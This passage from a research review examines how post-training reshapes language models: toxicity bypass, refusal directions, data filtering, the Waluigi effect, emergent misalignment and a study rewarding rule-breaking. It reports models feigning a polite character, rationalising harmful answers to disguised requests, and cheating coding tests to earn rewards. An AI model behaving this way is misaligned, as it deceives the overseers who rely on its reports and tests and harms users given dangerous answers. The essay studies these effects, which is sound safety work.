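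Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap in square brackets. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training.

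Suppose a polite reply starts with a probability of 2 per cent and an insult with 8 per cent. Training could move both to 4 per cent, cut only the insult to 2 per cent, or cut both to 1 per cent. In each case the ratio of the polite reply's probability to the insult's rises fourfold, so the loss is the same.

The formula contains no term for activations or for particular weights, so any internal change that widens the gap on the training prompts lowers the loss. Erasing whatever mechanism produces insults would lower it too, but no more than any other change that widens the gap equally. The gradient also shrinks as the gap grows, because it is proportional to σ(−β · gap).

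### The bypass account of toxicity

The bypass view comes from a study of GPT-2 Medium by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. It relies on a way of splitting an MLP block into its neurons:

MLP output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The closer the incoming activation x is to kᵢ, the more of vᵢ the neuron adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 such neurons in each of its 24 layers.

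Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify toxic online comments, then looked for the model's value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, but the neurons that wrote those vectors to the residual stream had become less active. Small changes in many earlier neurons had added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the keys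 that activate the toxic neurons.

The unchanged weights are weaker evidence for a bypass than they seem, because a short round of training usually leaves weights close to where they started, whatever the model learns. Better evidence is that Lee and colleagues restored the trained model's toxicity to 0.458, about its original level, so the old vectors evidently still worked when activated.

### A small change in almost every neuron

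If DPO works mainly by quieting a few toxic neurons, quieting those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024). In each pre-DPO model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO.

They also did this for all the neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen during training, a much larger set. The table gives the share of DPO's effect that each intervention reproduced. A share above 100 per cent means the patched model was less toxic than the DPO-trained model.

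| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Effect from 256 toxic neurons (%) | Effect from all neurons that moved away from toxicity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9 | 121 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5 | 117 |

The toxic neurons explain at most a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in two models. Lee and colleagues based their account on GPT-2 Medium, which happens to be the model that fits it best.

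To see where the rest comes from, let w be the direction of the toxicity probe. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is then

mᵢ (vᵢ · w).

DPO hardly changed the value vectors, so nearly all the change came from the activations mᵢ. Toxicity falls when activations decrease in neurons whose value vectors point towards it, or increase in neurons whose value vectors point away from it. Activations can be slightly negative, so Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons into four groups by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before training. They found that all four groups contributed to the reduction in toxicity, whereas Lee and colleagues had concentrated on neurons that pointed towards toxicity and had positive activations.

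Only 52 to 58 per cent of neurons moved away from toxicity, depending on the model, and the rest moved towards it. The overall reduction is therefore the net effect of a very large number of small changes that mostly cancelled out. Random changes would send about half the neurons each way, so many of the individual shifts may have no particular function.

The last column of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers picked only neurons that had moved in the right direction, which was almost bound to lower toxicity. They also ran a fairer test that used no activations from the trained model. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each, in the direction the probe implied. This lowered Llama's toxicity to 0.241, the same score DPO achieved, although the edited model did somewhat worse on a measure of text quality. Tiny changes spread across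 a network can therefore be enough to match DPO's reduction in toxicity, whether or not DPO relies on the same changes.

The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 Medium, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one of them and away from it along another.

This work revises the account of how the bypass happens but gives no sign that DPO removed anything. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". Other kinds of training may leave a different pattern. In a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced localised "wrappers" in the late layers. Lee and colleagues suspect that preference training spreads its changes more thinly because it penalises the model for departing too far from the frozen copy.

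### Refusal in base models

Training against harmful answers also has to replace them with something, usually a refusal. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, reports that this behaviour is often already present before post-training, although researchers had commonly assumed that post-training creates it from nothing.

On average, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48 per cent of 100 harmful requests laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, compared with 90 per cent for the chat versions. Both kinds of model refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. Post-training therefore made the models refuse many more harmful requests without making them refuse more harmless ones.

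Refusals in a base model have at least two ordinary explanations. First, a base model continues text, and a refusal is a plausible continuation when an "assistant" receives a harmful request. Second, recent pretraining data may make refusals more likely. It may contain replies from ChatGPT, and commenters on the post pointed out that developers had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's data and added instruction examples and model-written text to Qwen2's.

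LLaMA 1 helps separate these explanations because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Pythia 12B, an older model with well-documented training data, refused 13 per cent in a test reported in the comments. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused everything, though many of these refusals were statements that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. ChatGPT text in the pretraining data may have made base models' refusals more fluent, but it can't explain all of them.

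Steering gives some evidence that the base and chat versions of a model share a refusal mechanism. When Kissane and colleagues added a refusal direction to the base models' activations, the models refused more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, a direction computed from the chat model also controlled refusal in the base model. In LLaMA 1, however, a direction from the base version often produced claims not to understand the request. The researchers think post-training may have changed this model's refusal mechanism more drastically.

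*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained models from several families. Refusal directions from the post-trained models worked in the base models, but those from the base models had limited effect in the post-trained ones.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed OLMo 2 1B through its published training stages. Using the difference-of-means method, Labunets found no direction that controlled refusal in the base model, but found one after supervised fine-tuning. It had a larger effect in later stages.

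The results are compatible if base models have a refusal mechanism that harmful requests don't reliably trigger. A direction from the post-trained model could then activate that mechanism. A direction from the base model would mostly capture the difference between harmful and harmless topics, since the base model doesn't refuse consistently. Failing to find a refusal direction by this method therefore doesn't show that a base model has no refusal mechanism. Results from OLMo 2 1B also may not generalise, because it differs from Gemma and Qwen in size and pretraining data.

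Something similar seems to happen with representations of a model's own situation. Laubrock cites a 2026 study by Heidari and colleagues that tracked how one model represents whether someone is evaluating it. The base model already had this representation, and supervised fine-tuning amplified it.

Extra refusal training on top of ordinary post-training only slightly changed the similarity between the directions for different kinds of refusal. When Son and colleagues trained models further, the cosine between the knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions fell from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen, and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma. Each cosine compares two directions within the same model, so training could have rotated both together without changing it.

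### Knowledge and truth stay mostly in place

If post-training mainly changes dispositions, it should leave a model's factual knowledge largely intact. Du and colleagues tested this by mapping which layers and tokens moved each model's answer towards "TRUE". They used activation patching, much as Marks and Tegmark did with their statements about Chicago and Toronto.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, two of which were negated. The calculation sets all values in the lower half of the range to zero, which makes the maps look somewhat more alike than they are. But the subject, the object and the last token were the important positions in both models.

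Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. The post-trained model could still use the base model's representations of facts, but it had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use. The truth direction was very similar in the two models and worked in both.

A model's answers can be unstable even when its truth direction is stable. Laubrock's work on negated statements showed that post-training can correct a model's answers even when a probe could already separate true from false statements.

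### Changes between the request and the reply

Post-training teaches a model a format as well as new behaviour. The format includes template tokens, such as those that separate the user's text from the reply. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found many of the differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at these tokens.

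Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base direction has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Earlier crosscoders made too many features look this way, because their training penalised long directions and could shrink the base direction to zero even when the base model used the feature. The version Minder and colleagues used largely avoids this problem.

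In a middle layer, the method found chat-only features for several kinds of refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Other features responded to false claims by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens.

To test whether the template tokens matter, the researchers fed the base model's activations into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones. The difference was more than three times as large near the start of the reply as across the whole reply. Restoring the chat model's own activations at only the template tokens removed roughly half of the early difference.

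This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Post-training could leave the model's representation of the request mostly unchanged and alter how the model uses it in the few tokens before the reply. But Minder and colleagues studied one layer of a small model, and the later layers in their test always came from the chat model. Their method also can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old feature that now responds in new places, so it can't settle whether training removes old features or reuses them.

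Some of the change at template tokens may have nothing to do with behaviour, because learning the chat format would by itself produce large differences there. A base model has had little reason to learn what these tokens mean. Kissane and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when they used Gemma's chat template.

Laubrock found a comparable shift in a task unrelated to refusal, judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't. Post-training reduced the answers' sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, this change arose during supervised fine-tuning. From the middle layers onwards, the activations after the text carried this change, but those on the text itself did not.

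However, the weights responsible were in the early layers. These layers can produce a change that appears late in the prompt because they process the template and the question too.

Laubrock also retrained a model with 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles mixed into its fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. Probe results on the text itself changed little, so a small amount of training altered how the model used the information much more than how it encoded it.

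### Never teaching the content

Instead of suppressing a capability, developers can keep the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

The full filter has two stages. The first searches for terms from a list that a language model compiled from relevant scientific papers. More than 90 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. The second stage uses a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term list caught, about 8 per cent of the main pretraining data.

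The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions whose topics are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for guessing randomly among the four options. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options together and has to assign the correct answer a high probability.

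The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version. They scored above chance on multiple-choice questions, but clearly below the unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not drop.

O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered model a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on unwanted text become perpendicular to the original ones. Before any further training, this suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But continued training on unrelated Wikipedia text soon brought the knowledge back, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood.

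One would expect this if circuit breaking had left the knowledge hidden in the weights, whereas the filtered models had to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect the cost of collecting suitable data to be the larger obstacle.

Filtering doesn't give a model any tendency to withhold information. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it and answered well. Circuit breaking made models much less likely to answer this way, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every test. Teaching the models false biology was meant to go further, but it failed and often raised their scores.

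The experiments don't show how well this would work in a modern assistant, because the models were fairly weak, had no training as assistants and answered only short questions. A filter also can't easily separate dangerous from useful biology, and the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

Filtering seems much less effective against dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other 2025 studies in which developers removed toxic or other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training.

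They suggest that the difference depends on what the model has to learn. A specific laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no specialised knowledge. The other two studies proposed that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it. This explanation is plausible for dispositions, but the experiments differed in their models, filters and tests, as well as the content they removed.

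If this is correct, removing harmful text from the training data might weaken the representation of harmfulness that refusals partly depend on. Researchers could check this by comparing harmfulness directions in matched models trained with and without the harmful text.

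## Whether training against a behaviour makes the opposite easier to bring out

Preference training seems to bypass unwanted behaviour more than remove it, so a model may show that behaviour again if something undoes the bypass. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* (Nardo, 2023) made the stronger claim that training a model towards a desirable trait makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of the hero Luigi. Nardo calls a character who sincerely has the trait a luigi, and one who only pretends to have it a waluigi.

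### From a trait to its opposite

Nardo treats a language model as a simulator of all the people and characters who could have written the text so far. The model's prediction is a weighted mixture of what each would write next, and each new line shifts the weights towards those most likely to have written it, roughly as Bayes' rule would.

On this view, a character is a list of traits, each with a number for how strongly the character has it and in which direction. Nearly all the information goes into specifying what politeness or deceit is, and hardly any into the sign of the number. If K is the length of the shortest description,

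K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi).

So specifying a trait also provides most of the information needed to specify its opposite. Models' training text strengthens this link. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there discuss them, and a story with a kind hero probably has a cruel villain.

The same text also fits a character who only pretends to have the trait. In Nardo's example, a character called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible. Bob may mean it, or he may secretly love croissants and be lying to the authorities. Nardo argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly, has the same weakness. A character who is pretending and expects to be watched gives replies that earn high ratings, so the training doesn't select against it.

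The last step in the argument is that a switch to the opposite character is hard to undo. Either character is likely to give a polite reply, so politeness is weak evidence of sincerity, but a single hostile reply practically rules sincerity out. Nardo therefore conjectured that waluigis are attractor states, which any long enough conversation will fall into. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* cites conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing Chat turned rude and didn't become friendly again.

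The claim is about training, but the croissant example is a prompt, which can only select among characters the model can already simulate. Training could change which characters the model can simulate and how likely each one is.

### The feigning character in numbers

Suppose a model gives a 10 per cent chance to a polite character being a feigner, who would turn hostile with a probability of 5 per cent on each turn. The other 90 per cent goes to a sincere character who never turns hostile. After n polite turns, the chance that the character is feigning is

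P(feigning) = (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9).

Twenty polite turns lower the probability that the model is playing a hostile character from 10 to about 3.8 per cent. The asymmetry Nardo describes is real, because one hostile turn raises that probability to 100 per cent.

The chance that the conversation turns hostile is about 6.4 per cent over the first 20 turns and never exceeds 10 per cent, however long it lasts, because the character was sincere from the start in 90 per cent of cases. Each polite turn makes a later switch less likely.

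The argument partly holds if the model's memory is limited. If the model can use only the last 20 turns, the chance of feigning can't fall below 3.8 per cent, and each further turn has a 0.19 per cent chance of being hostile. About 86 per cent of conversations would then turn hostile within 1,000 turns. But with a memory of 200 turns, the chance of feigning falls to about four in a million, so the problem nearly disappears for a model that can read long conversations. Nardo later accepted that the switch is not inevitable.

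The jump to 100 per cent also depends on the sincere character never being hostile. If that character were hostile once in 1,000 turns, a hostile turn after 20 polite ones would raise the chance of feigning from 3.9 to only 67 per cent, and about 14 more polite turns would bring it back down to 50 per cent. Developers can encourage such recoveries by training on dialogues in which an assistant makes a mistake, apologises and carries on politely.

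Adding a third character to the same arithmetic gives a rough picture of training. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 45 per cent to the sincere character, 5 per cent to the feigner and 50 per cent to an openly rude character who is hostile on half of all turns. Suppose also that training consists of 20 examples of politeness. The feigner's share first rises to nearly 8 per cent, because the rude character's share shrinks faster, and then falls to 3.8 per cent. Over the same 20 examples, the rate of hostile turns falls from 25 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

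Nearly all the remaining hostility comes from the feigner, so it would be sudden and out of character. Politeness training made hostility over a hundred times rarer, but someone who looked only at the failures might conclude that it had created a hidden hostile character. Real training isn't Bayesian updating over three characters, so the example tests only the logic of the argument. It shows that feigners can remain after training without the opposite behaviour becoming easier to bring out.

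### Objections to the claim

The argument from description length depends on the opposite of a trait being hard to specify before post-training. If describing a trait took 20 bits and its sign took one more, training on the trait would shorten the description of its opposite from 21 bits to 1. But a base model has already learned what "kind" and "unkind" mean, so most of that reduction comes from pretraining. The reduction from post-training could be larger for an elaborate persona that exists only because of post-training.

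The opposite of a trained behaviour can take few words to describe and still be improbable. Training a model to be kind also penalises unkindness, so the model may almost never be unkind even if a small change would make it so. Similarly, a statement and its denial can lie close together in activation space and still lead to different answers.

Bing Chat is weak evidence that training a chatbot to be polite can make it rude, because its behaviour may have come from poor fine-tuning. Showing that the politeness training was the cause would require a comparison with a similar chatbot that had no such training.

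Capability is another confound. Post-training makes a model better at following instructions, including instructions to play a villain, so a trained assistant might produce a more convincing villain than its base model for reasons unrelated to its training in kindness. Researchers could check this by testing a trait the training never targeted, such as talking like a pirate. If that trait also became easier to bring out, the change would reflect general ability rather than a special link between opposites.

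The word "opposite" is ambiguous. The opposite of a therapist could be a patient, or someone who sets out to make patients worse. If researchers choose the opposite after seeing how a model misbehaves, they can count almost any failure as a waluigi.

### A formal model of hidden personas

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turned part of the conjecture into mathematics. They describe a model's distribution over outcomes as a combination of several personas' distributions:

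P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · P_n(o)^β_n,

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities do so. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. For small changes in the weights, the change in the model's log-probabilities is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σ Δβᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is persona i's list of log-probabilities with its average subtracted. A persona opposes Luigi if its v has a negative inner product with Luigi's, so that the two tend to favour different outcomes.

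Their theorem on the emergence of Waluigi assumes that Luigi's weight rises by δ while the model's overall behaviour moves by at most ε. If ε is small enough, the weights of other personas must change to offset part of Luigi's effect on behaviour. For example, Luigi and Waluigi might have vectors of length 1 that point in exactly opposite directions. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and the behaviour may move by at most 0.04, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.06, provided that both gain their weight from neutral personas.

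In this example the model still ends up 0.04 closer to Luigi, so hostile outputs become less likely even though Waluigi has gained weight. If the behaviour is allowed to move by 0.10 or more, Waluigi doesn't have to gain any weight. The result therefore depends on keeping behaviour almost unchanged while strengthening Luigi, but developers usually train a model to change its behaviour. Lee, Kondor and Ngo justify the limit on behaviour change partly by noting that fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model.

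Reducing the weight of other polite personas would also cancel Luigi's push, and the general form of the theorem allows for this. The simplified form rules it out by assuming that Waluigi is the only opposing persona and that none of the others loses weight. These assumptions contradict the conclusion because the weights add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and the other personas lose none, Waluigi must lose weight.

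Lee, Kondor and Ngo also prove that bringing out Waluigi first and then suppressing it, a strategy they call "manifest then suppress", can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. The result assumes a small limit on how far the final distribution may move from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and counts only first-order effects, meaning those proportional to the size of the change.

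Intuitively, a small change lowers the probability of bad outcomes in proportion to how well its direction matches them. Suppose the best direction available through Luigi has a match of 0.6, and Waluigi adds a perpendicular direction with a match of 0.3. The best combination of the two has a match of √(0.6² + 0.3²), or about 0.67, so a change of the same size lowers the probability of bad outcomes more.

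This gain requires that Waluigi's direction was not already available and that it captures some bad outcomes that the other directions miss. The theorem assumes such a direction exists, and doesn't show that training a real model to misbehave would produce one or that later training would suppress it cleanly. Lee, Kondor and Ngo call their analysis a theoretical baseline and note that its personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

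### Telling reversion from inversion

A trained model that misbehaves again may only be returning to its base model's behaviour, which is called reversion. The Waluigi effect requires inversion, where training makes the model more prone to the opposite of what it was trained to do than it would have been without the training. The two can look the same if researchers test only the trained model.

A fair test applies the same pressure, such as a hostile prompt or a set number of harmful training examples, to both the trained model and a model never trained on the trait. The table gives invented rates of hostile replies for three possible outcomes.

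| Outcome | Untrained model, before pressure (%) | Untrained model, after pressure (%) | Trained model, before pressure (%) | Trained model, after pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training still protects | 30 | 70 | 2 | 50 |
| Protection is gone | 30 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Inversion | 30 | 70 | 2 | 85 |

In the first row, pressure raises the trained model's hostility from 2 to 50 per cent and the original model's from 30 to 70 per cent. The training still protects the model under pressure, though comparing its 50 per cent with the original model's starting rate of 30 per cent would suggest inversion. The trained model's rate also rises more, by 48 percentage points against 40, because it starts lower. A bigger or faster fall in good behaviour is therefore not enough to show inversion. Testing for it requires comparing the levels the two models reach under the same pressure, or the pressure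 each needs to reach the same level.

The untrained model should also match the trained one in everything except the trait. If one has learned to follow instructions and the other is a base model, capability again confounds the comparison. Ideally, the control would receive the same amount of training on something neutral.

### Elasticity and the size of the data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a trained model behaves somewhat like a stretched spring. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a trained model's tendency to return to that behaviour quickly.

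Their explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than post-training. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely text needs a shorter code, so they measure how a model's compression of each dataset changes when a small third dataset disturbs it. Under their assumptions, the change is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂,

up to a constant factor. Here D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the post-training data and each Δ is the change for that dataset. If D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂, the disturbance affects what the model learned from D₂ roughly 1,000 times as much. In the spring analogy, a dataset's size plays the part of stiffness.

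The derivation treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and the most recent data usually has influence out of proportion to its size. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as the theory's main limitation. Even if the formula held exactly, it would explain why post-training is easier to disturb than pretraining, and so why a model might revert to its original behaviour, but not why it would go past it.

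Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saving every model at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on text generated by later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on text from earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was 0.2268 against 0.3229, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so part of the difference may be only because the earlier versions generated more predictable text.

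The rebound experiment bears more directly on Nardo's claim. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 desirable examples, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. One version used positive and negative film reviews, and the other used safe and unsafe replies. Models trained on more desirable examples started out better, but got worse faster once training on the opposite examples began, and ended up worse.

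Reversion to the base model could explain the faster fall, since a model that starts further away has further to go back. But reversion alone should make the models' scores converge, not cross. The models that started further away ended up worse, which is some evidence that more training in one direction made training in the other more effective.

But this result doesn't establish inversion. Every model in the main experiment was trained on at least 1,000 positive examples, so none received only the negative training. Thousands of positive film reviews also teach a model how to write film reviews, so a few hundred negative ones might be enough to change the tone, while a model trained on fewer positive reviews would still be learning the format. Training a control on the same number of neutral reviews could separate this explanation from inversion. Ji and colleagues interpret the result as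 a return towards pretraining, and attribute the levelling off at the end to the models getting close to it.

The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama showed the same pattern as its pretraining data increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The dataset-size argument predicts the TinyLlama result, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could explain the Qwen result without any tendency to return to earlier behaviour.

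### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained assistant to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it with other narrow datasets, including bad medical and risky financial advice.

Emergent misalignment resembles the Waluigi effect because a helpful assistant seems to turn into a villain after a small intervention. But Nardo's conjecture is about what happens when developers train a model to be good, whereas these researchers trained models on bad examples. Emergent misalignment would support the conjecture only if earlier training in good behaviour made the models more susceptible to it.

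Internal evidence suggests that the model already represented a villainous character before safety training. An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), looked for sparse autoencoder features that could steer the original model towards misalignment. The most effective one, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that try to change the assistant's character. Under the logit lens, its direction was most aligned with words about killing and attacks.

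Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or return a misaligned model to nearly its original rate of such answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

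This supports Nardo's claim that models learn villains from stories, but not the claim that training a model to play a hero makes the villain easier to bring out. A feature learned in pretraining could be just as easy to amplify in a model with no safety training.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether misaligned models go back to behaving like their base model. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistants on narrow datasets and had other language models score the harmlessness of the answers from 0 to 100. They then compared the scores with the base model's on each question.

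On 320 questions about harmful topics, all seven fine-tuned models differed significantly from the base model. On 1,414 ordinary user questions, three of five did. The fine-tuned models' scores were still weakly correlated with the base model's, at about 0.30 on average for both sets, so the base model's scores account for only about 9 per cent of the variation. Full reversion would have produced a much closer match.

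A difference from the base model doesn't prove inversion either. The significance tests don't show which model was more harmful, and the base model answered in a plain "Question, Answer" format because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Most importantly, the base model didn't receive the narrow fine-tuning, so it isn't a proper control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work use a cleaner control, a model trained to follow instructions but not to be safe.

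One of their datasets offers a partial substitute. It pairs questions from an online chemistry forum with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Good chemistry answers don't teach a model to be harmful, so the effect of the upvoted set looks like forgetting, where new training undoes some of the earlier safety training. The additional misalignment from the downvoted set is a better estimate of the effect of bad content.

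Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed activations at the last token of each prompt. They could largely reconstruct the changes on unrelated test prompts from the main directions of change on the training prompts. With 128 directions, the reconstructed and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. At layer 32 of 64, a test prompt's similarity to the training prompts explained about 84 per cent of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with about 3 per cent when the researchers used random directions. This suggests that fine-tuning shifts activations in much the same way on all prompts that the model represents similarly, which could produce broad misbehaviour without any stored opposite of the assistant.

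Emergent misalignment seems able to arise in a pretrained model too, according to a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite. This is the most relevant finding for inversion because, if it is right, emergent misalignment doesn't require earlier training in good behaviour. To find out whether such training makes it stronger or weaker, researchers would need to give the same bad data to models with and without that training.

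### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) come much closer to the right comparison in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, extra training in a particular character, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for acting against that character. They also trained the original model with the same rewards.

The constitution describing the character had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two are easy to measure because the original model rarely showed those preferences. Three versions of the constitution had the same rules but differed in how they justified them. One gave no reasons, another instructed the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived every rule except favouring America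 from American interests.

The researchers taught each constitution through synthetic documents, example answers and rewards from a judge model. Afterwards the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies. They also gave fewer harmful answers than the original model when a harmful request was disguised as a mathematics problem.

Next came rewards for answering those disguised requests. The table gives the main outcomes on held-out requests, combining the three constitutions.

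| Measure | Original model | Character-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers halfway through (%) | 82 | 60 |
| Harmful answers at the end | About equal | About equal |
| Harmful answers preceded by an argument that the rules don't apply (%) | 34 | 92 |

The character-trained models learned the opposite behaviour more slowly, whereas they would be expected to learn it faster if character training had made it easier to bring out. The halfway result is more informative than the final one, because by the end both kinds of model may have been near the highest rate of harmful answers this training could produce. Continuing to reward answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, and the rate of harmful answers ended at 65 per cent.

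A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the others, so the protection doesn't seem to come from that rule. Perhaps any extra training of this kind makes a model somewhat slower to change. This weakens the case that character training builds resistance to the specific behaviour it targets, but it doesn't support the Waluigi effect, which would make harmful answers easier to learn after training against harm.

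The reasoning that the models wrote before their answers did change. The original model often gave no justification for a harmful answer and treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. The character-trained models usually mentioned their rules and then argued that these didn't cover the case, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". Nardo's feigning character, as a secret rebel, would be expected to reject the rules, but these models kept them and interpreted them narrowly. However, written reasoning may not reveal everything that determines an answer, and Khursheed and colleagues did not examine the models' activations.

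In a separate experiment, they rewarded the models in coding environments where cheating could earn a high score. They then tested the models on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or by treating the test as a special case. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and adding rewards for following the constitution didn't stop them. But after the same rewards, they cheated only about half as often as the original model on a different kind of task, short written exercises with an exploitable scoring rule.

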